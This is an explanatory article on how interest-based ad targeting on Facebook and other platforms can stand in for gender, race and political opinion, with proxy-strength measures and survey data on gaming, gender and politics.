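# Interest-based ad targeting as a proxy for gender, politics and other protected traits

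## How does an ad platform decide what you are interested in, and how can that stand in for who you are?

Interest-based ad targeting means choosing who sees an online ad by what people appear to like. A platform such as Meta's Facebook records what its users do, assigns each of them to hundreds of interest categories, such as "console gamers" or "country music", and lets advertisers pick the categories they want to reach. Interests differ between men and women, between ethnic groups and between supporters of different parties, so an advertiser who picks an interest also selects people to some degree by sex, race or politics, even without meaning to.

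An advertiser who selects "console gamers" on Facebook and never touches the gender setting will still reach mostly men, because Facebook had placed 14.5% of American men and 5.9% of American women in that category, as Ali (2018) found in *Measuring Bias in Facebook's Ad-Targeting Attributes*, a master's thesis at Saarland University. This is ordinary, effective targeting for a company selling headsets, but when an employer advertises a job this way, a woman is less than half as likely as a man to be in the audience, even though the employer never asked for men.

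### From a click to a label

Facebook lets users see the interests on their own profile, each with a short reason why it is there. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) found six different reasons across 5.5 million such entries. Four name a specific action: the user clicked on a related ad, installed an app, liked a related Page (the public profile of a business, band, film or cause), or commented on, posted, shared or reacted to something. Another is the user's general activity on Facebook, and the last is that the user added the interest by hand.

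When someone likes a console maker's Page, for example, Facebook adds the topic it has already tied to that Page to the person's list of interests. Any advertiser who selects that topic can then reach that person. The exact method is secret, but patents point to further inputs, including search terms and the interests of friends, according to *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020).

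The process also reinforces itself. A user who clicks on a console ad is put in the gaming category, companies buy ads aimed at that category, and the user gets more gaming ads to click on. Ali suspected that this loop explained some odd results, such as the very large numbers of people Facebook listed as interested in "sales" and "design". He also found that far more categories leaned female than male, and thought this might be because women like Pages and click on ads more often than men do. If he was right, a label reflects how people behave on Facebook at least as much as what they care about.

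It is less clear how much activity outside Facebook affects the labels. Millions of websites carry the Facebook pixel, a piece of code that reports visits back to the company. Hitlin and Rainie (2019) wrote in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, a Pew Research Center report, that the categories might draw on this data. *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022) reports that Facebook says it infers interests and demographics only from what people do on the platform. For *Quantity vs. Quality*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019) had 220 people in the United States and Pakistan install a browser extension that copied their ad profiles and browsing history. Recent browsing could account for less than 9% of the interests in the median Facebook profile. That fits Facebook's claim, though Bashir and colleagues took it as a sign that data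 brokers and subtler kinds of tracking might matter.

Other companies use different data. Google's labels followed browsing and searches more closely, and the two together could explain 45% of a typical profile. BlueKai, a data broker that Oracle owned, merged web tracking with records from banks and shop loyalty cards. *What Twitter Knows* (Wei, Stamos and colleagues, 2020) reports that Twitter, now X, inferred interests from the accounts a person followed, the content of those accounts and the person's own activity. Bashir and colleagues found that a person's profile from Google, BlueKai or a smaller broker, eXelate, typically shared a quarter of its interests or less with that person's profiles on other platforms.

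### Why so many labels are wrong

A platform may label you as interested in something because of an action that doesn't show you like it. Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das set up 14 new Facebook accounts, carried out planned activities on them and tracked which interests appeared. Just scrolling through a Page was enough to produce one, according to *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*, an account of the work from their university, NC State. The labeling also ignored context. Sabir gives the example of a user who posts about how much they dislike green cheese and then starts to get ads for it. Of the interests the 14 accounts collected, 33.22% were inaccurate or irrelevant. When the researchers asked 146 real users about their own lists, the figure was 29.3%.

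Estimates of accuracy depend on what people are asked. Participants in the study by Bashir and colleagues were strongly interested in only 27% of the interests they rated, but this is a stricter test than asking whether a label is wrong. People give more favorable ratings when asked about their list as a whole. In Hitlin and Rainie's survey of 963 American Facebook users, 59% said the list reflected them very or somewhat accurately and 27% said it did not. Nearly three-quarters had not known that the list existed. Google users responded similarly in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), where 65 of 133 rated their interests moderately or extremely accurate. However, 54 explained that some of the inferences were wrong, including one who found anime and bread makers on the list but had never looked at either.

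Facebook also assigns popular interests very freely. In the music study, it labeled 81% of respondents as interested in rock, and even classical music, the least common genre, was assigned to one in four. For rock, electronic music and hip-hop, more respondents had the label than said they liked the genre.

Labels that describe the person directly can also be wrong. Facebook used to assign some American users a "multicultural affinity" with Black, Hispanic or Asian American culture, and 39% of those who had one told Pew that they did not belong to the group. In Wei and colleagues' study of 231 Twitter users, 19.9% had received some ads aimed at men and others aimed at women. So when interest categories are compared with direct labels as guides to who somebody is, some of those labels are guesses too.

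### How a wrong label can still sort people

Despite these errors, advertisers can still use interests to reach a particular group. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example. Facebook offered advertisers an interest named "The Breakfast Club (movie)", after the 1985 film, and the users assigned to it were predominantly Black. The likely reason is that Facebook's software confused the film with an unrelated radio show of the same name. Many of these users may not have cared about the film, but an advertiser who selected this category would still have reached a mostly Black audience.

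"The Breakfast Club (movie)" is a proxy, meaning a category that seems neutral but is unevenly spread between groups, so selecting it also selects by group. Sapiezynski and colleagues also give the clearer example of music, where most users with an interest in country are white and most with an interest in R'n'B are Black. A category can be a proxy even if its label is false. Hitlin and Rainie similarly suggested that the name of a political category may matter less to advertisers than how it groups people. A person who would never call themselves liberal can still behave online like people who do.

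The effect of labelling errors on a proxy depends on who is mislabelled. Suppose a category correctly contains 20% of men and 10% of women, so it is twice as common among men. If the platform then wrongly adds a random tenth of everyone else, the category contains 28% of men and 19% of women, and is only about one and a half times as common among men. Random errors like these weaken a proxy. The error over the radio show had the opposite effect because it fell on one programme's audience, so the mistake itself separated those listeners from other people.

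An interest can also indicate a user's politics indirectly, through demographics. *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022) analysed 299,327 Facebook interests alongside the ideology and demographics of the users who held them, and attributed the most extreme political leanings among lifestyle interests to demographic differences. If so, a hobby may lean towards one party mainly because it appeals to an age group or ethnic group that does.

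Advertisers used people's interests to reach particular groups before social media existed. An advertiser who wanted men could buy a page in *Men's Health*. American campaigns bought customer records from loyalty programmes, magazine subscriptions, online shops and car dealers, then matched them with voter records to work out which makes of car or types of alcohol each party's voters preferred. Outreach of this kind helped George W. Bush win re-election in 2004. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign added extensive surveys and used them to predict how individual voters would respond to different conversation scripts. Campaigns had to assemble this data themselves, but Facebook collected the data, made the inferences and offered the result as a service. Andreou, Silva and colleagues showed in *Measuring the Facebook Advertising Ecosystem* that by 2019 anyone with an account could become an advertiser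 within minutes without proving who they were.

### Building an audience

Advertisers can combine categories. Ali describes the three boxes that Facebook offered in 2018. Categories in the "include" box work as alternatives (OR), so each addition makes the audience larger. The "narrow" box adds a condition that people must also meet (AND). The "exclude" box removes anyone who matches. His example is an audience interested in electrical or software engineering, and also in mathematics, but not in design:

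(electrical engineering ∨ software engineering) ∧ mathematics ∧ ¬design

Narrowing an audience to people who are in two categories at once can produce a much stronger proxy than either category alone. If each category is twice as common among men as among women, and the two are statistically independent within each sex, then men are four times as likely as women to be in both. Excluding a small category skews the audience less. If the category contains 20% of men and 10% of women, excluding it still leaves 80% of the men and 90% of the women. Andreou and colleagues found that 24% of the advertisers they observed used more than one attribute, and some used as many as 105.

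The tools have changed since. The January 2025 version of Meta's developer guide, *Flexible Targeting*, still describes the AND and OR logic but no longer includes the exclusion field documented in an older version. Advertisers lost the ability to exclude people by interest in ordinary campaigns on 31 March 2025, though they can still exclude lists of people, according to *Meta Killed Detailed Targeting Exclusions*, a post by the marketing vendor Wicked Reports. In October 2025 Meta merged some interests into broader ones, but it promised in *Introducing Graph API v24 and Marketing API v24* (2025) to keep a wide variety of them.

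Instead of using interest categories, an advertiser can target a custom audience, which is a list of particular people. The advertiser can upload names, email addresses or phone numbers for the platform to match to accounts, or have the platform list people who have used the advertiser's website or app.

To build a lookalike audience, the platform starts from such a list and finds other users who resemble the people on it. Facebook does not disclose how it measures similarity. Earlier research that Sapiezynski and colleagues cite found that the demographic and political leanings of the original list carry over to the new audience.

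Delivery optimisation comes last. An advertiser's budget seldom covers everyone in the chosen audience, so the platform's software decides who among them sees the ad, based on the advertiser's goal, such as clicks or purchases, and the platform's own goals, such as keeping people on the site. This can skew the audience further without any instruction to do so. The software is also taking over more of the targeting. Meta's *Audiences Overview*, updated in June 2026, describes a "broad" approach in which the advertiser sets little more than location or age and the delivery system finds the people. The trade digest Swipe Insight reported in *Meta Ads update makes detailed targeting mostly a suggestion* (2026) that, for many campaign goals, the system can now show ads to people outside the interests an advertiser selects.

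### Who chooses the proxy

Advertisers can use a proxy on purpose. For example, an employer who wants male applicants but isn't allowed to filter by gender might pick "console gamers" because the category leans male.

Interest targeting can also favour one group without the advertiser noticing. Ali found that Facebook had put 40.1% of users with household incomes above $350,000 in the category "higher education", compared with 32.7% of those with incomes of $40,000 to $75,000. A college that selects this category just to reach people who might want a degree therefore skews its audience towards richer users.

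An algorithm may also arrive at a proxy that the advertiser didn't choose. If the advertiser selects no interests and most of the early clicks come from men, the delivery software gives weight to whatever the people who clicked have in common, which may well include gaming. Because the advertiser didn't choose a category, there is none for anyone to inspect.

American law treats a deliberate proxy differently from a neutral practice that happens to harm one group, so an advertiser's intent can matter a great deal. Targeting settings rarely show that intent, because an advertiser who wanted to reach men and one who wanted to sell headsets could both choose "console gamers". Occasionally there is a record of the motive. Wei and colleagues found that one of the lists advertisers had uploaded to Twitter was named "Christian Audience to Exclude".

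The legal questions a proxy raises also depend on which trait it stands in for. A protected trait is a characteristic on which the law forbids some kinds of unequal treatment, and the list varies by country and by field. Facebook's 2019 settlement with American civil rights organisations covered race, colour, national origin, ethnicity, gender, age, religion, family status, disability and sexual orientation. Neither the settlement nor the federal laws on housing, jobs and credit cover political opinion. European data protection law sets stricter conditions for companies' use of special category data, which is personal data that reveals such things as ethnic origin, religion, health or political opinions. Gender is not a special category, although European equality law does protect people against sex discrimination. An interest that leans both male and conservative can therefore raise a discrimination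 question in the United States because it is a proxy for gender, and a data protection question in Europe because it is a proxy for political opinion.

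## How is the strength of a proxy measured?

In 2018, Facebook advertisers could reach about 110 million men and 130 million women in the United States. About 16 million of the men and 7.7 million of the women were in the category "console gamers". These counts are enough to measure how well the category stands in for gender, but the right calculation depends on what you want to know. An advertiser may care what share of the people who see an ad will be men, while a woman looking for a job cares how her chance of seeing the ad compares with a man's.

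The counts are calculated from the percentages in Ali's thesis. Facebook estimates how many people match an ad's settings before the advertiser pays anything. Ali wrote software that requested these estimates in bulk, without running an ad. He collected the 323 interests and 264 behaviours that Facebook listed for advertisers to browse. For each one, he requested estimates of how many Americans it included, how many of them were men or women, and how many belonged to each ethnic group and income band.

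Facebook had both a "console gamers" behaviour and a "game consoles" interest. The interest included 13.6% of men and 7.4% of women. The two labels covered roughly the same hobby, but one was a noticeably stronger proxy for gender than the other.

### Six measures

In the formulas below, m is the fraction of men in a category, w is the fraction of women in it, and b is men's share of everyone the advertiser could reach. Men made up 45.8% of Facebook's American users in Ali's data, so b is 0.458.

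| Measure | Formula | Question | Console gamers | Game consoles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penetration | group members in the category ÷ all group members | How common is the label within one group? | 14.5% of men, 5.9% of women | 13.6% of men, 7.4% of women |
| Disparity | m − w | How many percentage points separate the groups? | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Representation ratio | m ÷ w | How many times as likely is a man to be in the audience as a woman? | 2.46 | 1.84 |
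| Skew score | (m − w) ÷ (m + w) | Which way does the category lean, and how far, between −1 and 1? | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Group share | bm ÷ (bm + (1 − b)w) | What fraction of the audience are men? | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Recall | group members in the audience ÷ all group members | How much of the whole group does the audience contain? | 14.5% of men | 13.6% of men |

Penetration describes a label, while recall describes the finished audience. The two are equal here because the audience is a single category, but they can differ when an advertiser combines categories, excludes one or uploads a list.

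Disparity and the representation ratio can rank categories differently. Ali ranked by disparity, which put "trucks" at the top of the male list, with 20.9% of men and 10% of women, a disparity of 10.9 points. "Console gamers" has a smaller disparity but a higher ratio, 2.46 compared with 2.09 for "trucks", because it includes fewer people of either sex. "Basketball" has a disparity of 5.9 points, almost the same as "game consoles", but it includes 28.2% of men and 22.3% of women, so a man is only 1.26 times as likely as a woman to be in it. For job ads, the ratio is usually more useful because it compares the two groups' chances of being in the audience.

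The skew score, which Sapiezynski and colleagues used in their work on political ads, contains the same information as the ratio R and equals (R − 1) ÷ (R + 1). Unlike the ratio, it is symmetric around zero. A category twice as common among men scores 0.33 and one twice as common among women scores −0.33, whereas their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The drawback is that strong proxies get similar scores. A ratio of 9 gives 0.8 and a ratio of 19 gives 0.9.

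Ali also needed some way to tell which gaps were large enough to matter. A significance test doesn't help much with 240 million people, because almost any gap passes it. He therefore added Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

h = |2(arcsin √m − arcsin √w)|

By convention, a Cohen's h of 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. "Console gamers" comes to 0.29 and "game consoles" to 0.20, so both count as small. The value is low even for a category that is two and a half times as common among men, because most men and most women are outside it. But if an employer shows a vacancy only to people in the category, women are still less likely than men to see it, so h is a poor guide to the harm.

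All of these numbers measure Facebook's labels, which can differ a lot from people's actual interests. Ali asked 300 Americans which careers had ever interested them, and 11.7% of men and 1.3% of women chose construction. Facebook had put 16.4% of men and 15.4% of women in its construction category, a ratio of 1.06. The survey was small, so the exact size of the gap in interest is uncertain, but Facebook's label was clearly almost useless as a proxy for men even though the interest itself was strongly male. For the same reason, a survey of who plays video games can't measure how well a gaming category works as a proxy.

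### Shutting out women without reaching men

An ad aimed only at "console gamers" leaves out 94.1% of women and 85.5% of men, or about 94 million men. The category excludes most women because it excludes most people, but it is a proxy for gender because it excludes a somewhat larger share of women than of men.

Such a category can be harmful despite its low recall. An employer who used it to reach men would miss most of them, but doesn't need 110 million men to fill one vacancy. *On the Potential for Discrimination via Composition* (Venkatadri and Mislove, 2020) reports that the typical advertiser spends at most a few hundred dollars on an ad and gets tens of thousands of views. That advertiser could pay to reach only a small fraction of the 16 million men in "console gamers".

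Recall matters more when an advertiser wants to reach a whole group, as a public health campaign might. It also matters when an advertiser excludes the category, since excluding a small category skews the audience less than selecting it. Excluding "console gamers" would have left 85.5% of men and 94.1% of women in the audience. Men would then have been 0.91 times as likely as women to be included, and their share of the audience would have fallen only from 45.8% to 43.5%.

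### The same category on a different platform

Group share depends partly on who else uses the platform. The simplest way to see this is to count men per woman:

men per woman in the audience = men per woman on the platform × representation ratio

On Facebook in 2018 there were 0.85 men for every woman, and men were 2.46 times as likely as women to be in the "console gamers" category. Multiplying these gives 2.08 men per woman in the category, which is the 67.5% male share in the table. On a hypothetical platform where only a quarter of users are men, a category that reached the same share of men and the same share of women would have 0.82 men per woman. Its audience would be 55% women, although a man would still be 2.46 times as likely as a woman to be in it.

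The effect is greatest for small groups. *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher, Ali and colleagues, 2018) reports that men whom Facebook recorded as interested in men made up 38.6% of the audience for an interest in the website myGayTrip.com, but only 0.38% of Facebook's American users. These percentages imply that men in this group were about 165 times as likely as other users to have the interest. It is therefore a far stronger proxy than any gaming label, even though most of its audience was outside the group.

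Facebook's gender balance has changed little since Ali's measurements. NapoleonCat's *Facebook users in United States of America* (2026), which draws on Meta's advertising data, puts men at 46.9% of users in August 2026, although the monthly table on the same page has 47.4%. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of comments on social media, reports a figure of 46.8% for American adults across Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. If the percentages of men and women classed as "console gamers" had also stayed the same, men would now be 68% or 69% of the category. That assumption is doubtful, because Meta has reorganised its categories since 2018 and people's habits have changed, so Ali's percentages are best read as a historical measurement of one platform in one country.

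### Adding conditions

An advertiser who combines categories gets a stronger proxy but lower recall. The "motorcycles" category held 15.5% of men and 6.9% of women. If an interest in motorcycles is unrelated to an interest in console games within each sex, 2.2% of men and 0.4% of women would be in both "motorcycles" and "console gamers". Compared with "console gamers" alone, the representation ratio would rise from 2.46 to 5.5, and men's share of the audience would rise from 67.5% to 82%. Recall would fall from 14.5% of men to 2.2%, or from 16 million men to about 2.5 million.

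If the advertiser instead targets people in either category, recall rises to 27.8% of men and the ratio drops only slightly, to 2.2. Joining several male-leaning categories with OR therefore reaches more men without losing much of the skew, while AND produces a smaller but more heavily male audience.

The ratios for single categories can understate how skewed a combination will be, because real interests are seldom unrelated. Venkatadri and Mislove tested pairs of categories in the restricted version of Facebook's tools that advertisers must use for housing, jobs and credit. An interest in electrical engineering was 3.71 times as common among men as among women, and an interest in cars 2.18 times as common. If the two interests had been unrelated within each sex, the ratio for the pair would have been about 8.1. It was 12.43, because the two interests were more strongly associated among men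 than among women.

They also measured how much this reduced reach. The typical pair among those that leaned most strongly towards women contained 570,000 women, or 0.47% of the women on the platform, compared with 3.2 million for a typical single category. Running ads to several pairs recovered some of the loss. The most female pair contained 1.1 million women, and the ten most female pairs together contained 6.1 million.

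### Judging the audience instead of the settings

Speicher and colleagues compared three ways to decide whether an ad's targeting is discriminatory. The first is to judge the advertiser's intent, but intent is hard to observe, and this test overlooks unintended exclusion. The second is to check the targeting settings. Facebook had banned the category "African American affinity" for housing, job and credit ads, but such a ban does not cover other ways to reach the same audience, such as uploaded lists. The third, which the researchers favored, is to look at who ends up in the audience, however the advertiser chose it.

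The test uses the representation ratio, which is a group's rate of inclusion in an audience divided by everyone else's. It flags an audience if the ratio is above 1.25 or below 0.8. The lower threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is a warning sign. The upper threshold is its reciprocal. Women's rate was 41% of men's in "console gamers", 54% in "game consoles" and 79% in basketball, so all three audiences are flagged, though basketball only narrowly.

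Speicher and colleagues offered 1.25 as one reasonable threshold and did not derive it from anything particular to advertising. In Venkatadri and Mislove's study, a tenth of the individual categories in Facebook's restricted tools had a ratio of 1.84 or more towards men, and another tenth had 0.5 or less. The threshold would therefore flag at least a fifth of the categories that Facebook had kept for these sensitive ads, for gender alone. It works better for choosing which ads to examine than for judging them.

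The ratio also needs a comparison group, which Speicher and colleagues limit to the "relevant audience", the users who would find the ad useful and might respond to it. Suppose a targeted audience contains 350 men and 150 women. If the ad is for gaming headsets and the relevant audience is 700 men and 300 women, the targeted audience includes half of each and the ratio is 1. If the ad is for a warehouse job and the relevant audience is 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the same targeted audience includes 35% of the men and 15% of the women, and the ratio is 2.3.

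This makes sense, but people can disagree about who is relevant. An employer hiring engineers could say that most qualified people are men, so a mostly male audience is fair. A woman with an engineering degree could reply that Facebook's label doesn't measure qualifications, and that she was left out because of what she clicks on. Speicher and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the relevant audience had the same makeup as the whole population, and Venkatadri and Mislove likewise used all American users. This default is sensible for most job and housing ads, but it will overstate the unfairness of ads for products bought mostly by one sex.

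### What the audience test found

Speicher and colleagues first tested interests and other ready-made categories. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose public records include race, and counted how many people on each list had each label. "African American affinity" was 7.06 times as common among Black voters as among other voters. The ratio was 6.44 for "very liberal" and 4.91 for an interest in online games. In this sample, the interest in online games was a much better proxy for race than "console gamers" was for gender. For Asian voters, liberal politics, frequent travel and vegetarianism were stronger proxies than any affinity label.

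Researchers also collected about 240,000 of the more obscure interests that advertisers could find by typing in a search box. Women were 90% of the audience for the magazine *Marie Claire*, compared with 54% of Facebook's American users. Advertisers could find stronger proxies by following Facebook's suggestions of similar interests. In six steps, they could get from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, to "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

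Advertisers can also target by gender without using interests, by uploading a list of people. Speicher and colleagues took 10,000 random voters recorded as men in a state voter file, which any advertiser can download for free, and gave Facebook their names and contact details but not their sex. Facebook matched 6,500 of them to accounts that ads could reach, and 81.5% of those were men according to Facebook. The equivalent list of women produced an audience that was 91.4% female. Both audiences were more uniform in gender than any that the gaming categories offer.

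The test of lookalike audiences showed that a small skewed list can produce a much larger skewed audience. From each list of 10,000 voters, Facebook built five audiences of about 4.2 million people, starting with the closest matches. The test measured skew as representation bias, which is a trait's share of the audience divided by its share of the population. For African American affinity, it was 5.52 on the original list of Black voters and 5.24 in the closest lookalike audience. The skew weakened as the matches became less close, but only one of the lookalikes built from the four ethnic lists fell below 1.25, and that was the closest match to the list of white voters.

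Representation bias is easy to mistake for the representation ratio, but the two can differ for the same audience. For men in "console gamers", representation bias is 1.47, because men's share rises from 45.8% on Facebook to 67.5% in the audience, while the representation ratio is 2.46. Representation bias also has a ceiling that depends on the size of the group. For men on Facebook, the ceiling is about 2.2, which an audience with no women would reach.

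### Sources of error

Every figure here is based on a rounded estimate. Venkatadri and Mislove found in 2020 that Facebook rounded its estimates to two significant figures and never returned a number below 1,000. Ali's percentages are consistent with the same rounding. If they were rounded this way, the true ratio was between 2.2 and 2.8 for "console gamers" and between 1.6 and 2.1 for "game consoles", so both are well above 1.25. Rounding distorts the ratio much more in small places. If a town had 900 men and 300 women in a category, Facebook would have reported 1,000 of each, hiding the skew.

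Meta now gives the size of an uploaded audience as a range, so *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) had to use the midpoint. The paper also found that Meta matches some groups' records to accounts more often than others'. A list with equal numbers of men and women can therefore produce an unequal audience before any interest targeting is applied.

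The measurements also depend on the accuracy of the platform's gender labels. Facebook's users report their own gender, and Ali found the overall split close to census figures, with 3.4 points fewer men. Some individual labels will still be wrong, and errors unrelated to the interest being measured make a proxy look weaker than it is. If 5% of the people Facebook listed under each sex belonged to the other, and these errors were unrelated to gaming, the true ratio for "console gamers" would be about 2.8 instead of the measured 2.46.

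Other errors can make a proxy look stronger than it is. If a platform guesses gender from browsing, it may record a woman who visits gaming sites as a man, and her visits then count as evidence that gamers are male. Google infers some of its labels from behaviour and gives some users no gender label. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) note in *Into the Unknown* that these unknown users are not a random sample. They are more likely to be non-binary or to have little online activity, which is associated with lower income. A comparison of men with women leaves them out.

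Reach estimates also count accounts, some of which are fake or duplicates. DataReportal's *Facebook Users, Stats, Data & Trends for 2025* (2025) cautions that advertising reach does not directly measure how many people use the platform. Fake and duplicate accounts affect the ratio only if they are more common in one group than in the other.

Comparing two groups can also miss a skew within them. For example, a category might contain 10% of younger men, 30% of younger women, 30% of older men and 10% of older women, where all four groups are the same size. It would then contain 20% of men and 20% of women, giving a representation ratio of 1 and a skew score of 0, even though an older woman is only a third as likely as an older man to be in it.

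## What does an interest in gaming reveal about gender and politics?

American men and women are almost equally likely to play video games, but men are far more likely to call themselves gamers. In a 2015 survey for Pew Research Center's *Gaming and Gamers*, 50% of men and 48% of women said they ever played, on any device, but only 15% of men and 6% of women said the word "gamer" described them. An audience of everyone who plays would therefore be almost useless as a proxy for gender, while an audience of self-described gamers would be about as strong a proxy as Facebook's "console gamers" category, which men were 2.46 times as likely as women to be in.

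Many people do not make this distinction. In the same survey, 60% of adults thought that most players were men, as did 57% of the women who played.

### Who counts as a gamer

The broadest definition of a gamer is the one used by the Entertainment Software Association, the industry's American trade group, which counts anyone who plays for at least an hour a week on any device, including a phone. For its *Essential Facts About the U.S. Video Game Industry* (2026), YouGov surveyed 13,545 people in February 2026 and found that 53% of players were male and 46% female. If the country has about as many men as women, a man is about 1.15 times as likely as a woman to play.

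A trade group has an interest in showing that everyone plays, but its figure of 63% of adults fits with other evidence. In Verasight's *A third of Americans don't play video games at all*, a November 2025 poll of 1,000 adults, 68% said they played on at least one day in a typical week.

The link between gaming and gender varies with age. Among Americans aged 14 to 29, 91% of males and 73% of females play video games every week, according to the Entertainment Software Association. Among those aged 62 to 80, 47% of males and 52% of females do, so an audience of older players would lean slightly female.

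Teenagers show the widest gap between playing and identifying as a gamer. In a 2023 survey for Pew Research Center's *Teens and Video Games Today* (2024), 97% of boys and about three-quarters of girls played video games, but 62% of boys and only 17% of girls considered themselves gamers.

The device also makes a difference. The polling company YouGov asked 1,137 adult citizens how often they played on a console, a computer or a phone (*2024 Crosstabs*, 2025). The table combines daily and weekly players and shows them beside Pew's results.

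| Definition | Men or boys | Women or girls | Representation ratio | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who ever play | 50% | 48% | 1.0 | Pew Research Center |
| Adults who call themselves gamers | 15% | 6% | 2.5 | Pew Research Center |
| The same, aged 18 to 29 | 33% | 9% | 3.7 | Pew Research Center |
| Teenagers who call themselves gamers | 62% | 17% | 3.6 | Pew Research Center |
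| Teenagers who play every day | 61% | 22% | 2.8 | Pew Research Center |
| Adults who play on a console at least weekly | 29% | 12% | 2.4 | YouGov |
| Adults who play on a computer at least weekly | 36% | 21% | 1.7 | YouGov |
| Adults who play on a phone at least weekly | 50% | 55% | 0.9 | YouGov |

The ratio runs from 0.9 to 3.7 depending on the definition, so two advertisers who both say they target "gamers" could reach very different audiences. Morning Consult, another polling company, reported a similar pattern in *A Data Deep Dive on the Video Game Consumer* (2025). Women made up 52% of the people who play on phones, 44% of those who play on computers and 33% of those who play on consoles.

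A console audience is therefore about two-thirds male, almost exactly the share Ali measured for Facebook's "console gamers" in 2018. But the share of each sex with Facebook's label was only about half the share who told YouGov in 2025 that they played on a console every week. The dates and methods differ, so the match between the ratios may be partly luck. Still, the match suggests that the label can miss many players and separate men from women about as well as a survey question does.

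Males and females also tend to play different genres. Among players aged eight and over, 50% of males and 23% of females regularly played shooters, and 36% and 14% played sports games, according to the Entertainment Software Association. Puzzle games were more popular with females, at 71% compared with 49% of males. If 53% of all players are male, then men and boys are about 71% of shooter players but only 44% of puzzle players. A gaming campaign targeted at fans of one puzzle game would therefore reach more women than men.

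GamesBeat's *Exploring the gamer–player divide* (2025) reports that 64% of people who played games every week did not strongly identify as gamers, based on a poll of 2,400 people in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada by the media group Publicis Media and the marketing company Livewire. They played about as much as people who preferred other labels. Platforms assign gaming labels based on activity and don't ask people what they call themselves, which makes the finding less important to advertisers.

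### How much men and women play

Surveys depend on people's memories of how long they play, but Ballou's *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play* analysed 1.5 million hours of play recorded by the gaming services Steam, Xbox and Nintendo for 3,768 American and British adults aged 18 to 40. The men averaged 8.1 hours a week and the women 5.2. Shooters took up 33% of the average man's playing time and 24.4% of the average woman's, although 17% of the women spent a larger share of their time on shooters than the average man did.

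By contrast, in a poll of 1,679 women and 397 men in the United States by the research company MarketCast, women reported playing games for 19.8 hours a week and men for 18.9, according to GamesBeat's *Data report* (2025). The difference was not statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies counted different games and recruited different people. Ballou left out phone games, which women play at least as often as men, and the Nintendo records covered only games that Nintendo publishes. Faulty memory may contribute, but Ballou cites earlier research on the online game *EverQuest II* in which women were more likely than men to under-report their playing time. The same error in the MarketCast poll would have made the women's hours too low.

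Neither study shows how much a typical American man or woman plays. Ballou's participants had to play for at least an hour a week, mostly on the services in the study, and agree to share their records. Men were 62% of the sample, and 24% of participants had an ADHD diagnosis, about four times the rate among American adults.

### Why a weak predictor can still tilt an audience

Ballou also found that gender alone accounted for 2.7% of the variation in weekly hours of play. Age, gender, ethnicity and neurodiversity together, including their interactions, accounted for 5.0%. The highest figure for any measure of play was 5.4%, for the number of sessions, so even together these traits predict very little about how someone plays.

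It would be easy to conclude that gaming must then be a poor proxy for gender, but the same calculation for Facebook's "console gamers" shows why this is wrong. For a category that people are either in or out of, the share of variation that gender explains is

b(1 − b)(m − w)² ÷ c(1 − c)

where m, w and b mean the same as in the earlier formulas and c is the fraction of all users in the category. For "console gamers", c is 0.098 and the answer is about 2.1%. So gender explains hardly any of the variation in who is in the category, yet the people in it are 67.5% male.

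The two numbers are compatible because the first covers all Facebook users, 90% of whom are outside the category. An ad aimed at the category reaches only the other 10%, where men are much more common.

A platform can also turn a small average difference into a large one by labelling only the keenest players. In Ballou's data, the gap between men's and women's average hours is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Suppose hours followed a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes. A category that included the top half of men would include about 36% of women, so men would be 1.4 times as likely to be in it. If it included only the top tenth of men, it would include about 5% of women, and men would be nearly twice as likely to be in it. For the top hundredth of men, the ratio would be about 2.7. Real playing time doesn't follow a bell curve, so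 these figures only illustrate why a label for dedicated players can be a much stronger proxy for gender than a label for anyone who has opened a game.

### What is known about players' politics

No published study appears to have measured how many Republicans and Democrats a platform has put in a gaming category. Some states' voter files record party registration, so researchers could upload lists of voters by party, as Speicher and colleagues did by race. For now, the evidence comes from surveys of people who play games.

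*Playing Politics* (Reisinger, 2019), a *Fortune* article, reports that in the games industry's own 2019 survey of about 4,000 adults, 37% of players considered themselves Democrats, 33% Republicans and 18% independents. Without the same figures for people who don't play, we can't tell whether players' politics differ from theirs. The survey is also seven years old and defines players broadly, including people who do puzzles on their phones.

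Sean Pauley, Wil Dubree and Brule Woods, doctoral students at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, studied gamers' values rather than their political parties. They used American consumer surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020, in which 77,018 respondents rated the importance of traditional gender roles, social tolerance and equality. Dolan (2026), in *Contrary to stereotypes, gamers tend to be more inclusive*, reports that people who played video games cared less about traditional gender roles than the general public did and more about tolerance and equality. Players of shooters were also more inclusive on gender roles and equality, but did not differ significantly on tolerance. Users of Xbox Live, an online service with a reputation for hostile players, were more inclusive on gender roles and tolerance and no different on equality.

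These findings need care when applied to advertising. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and education, so they compared players with similar people who don't play. An advertiser targeting players makes no such adjustment, and many of the players it reaches are young men. The three questions are also only loosely related to how people vote.

A gaming category could lean towards one party simply because of who plays, even if games don't change anyone's political views. In Verasight's *Few Americans credit video games for shaping their politics*, a poll from October 2024, only 15% of adults agreed that games had played an important role in forming their political beliefs.

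The YouGov poll, which recorded both gaming habits and votes, is the closest thing to a direct test. Among people who voted in 2024, 19% of Kamala Harris's voters and 19% of Donald Trump's played on a console at least weekly, although men were 2.4 times as likely as women to do so. For computer games the figures were 31% of Harris voters and 29% of Trump voters, and for phone games 52% and 50%. By party, 22% of Democrats, 22% of independents and 17% of Republicans played on a console every week.

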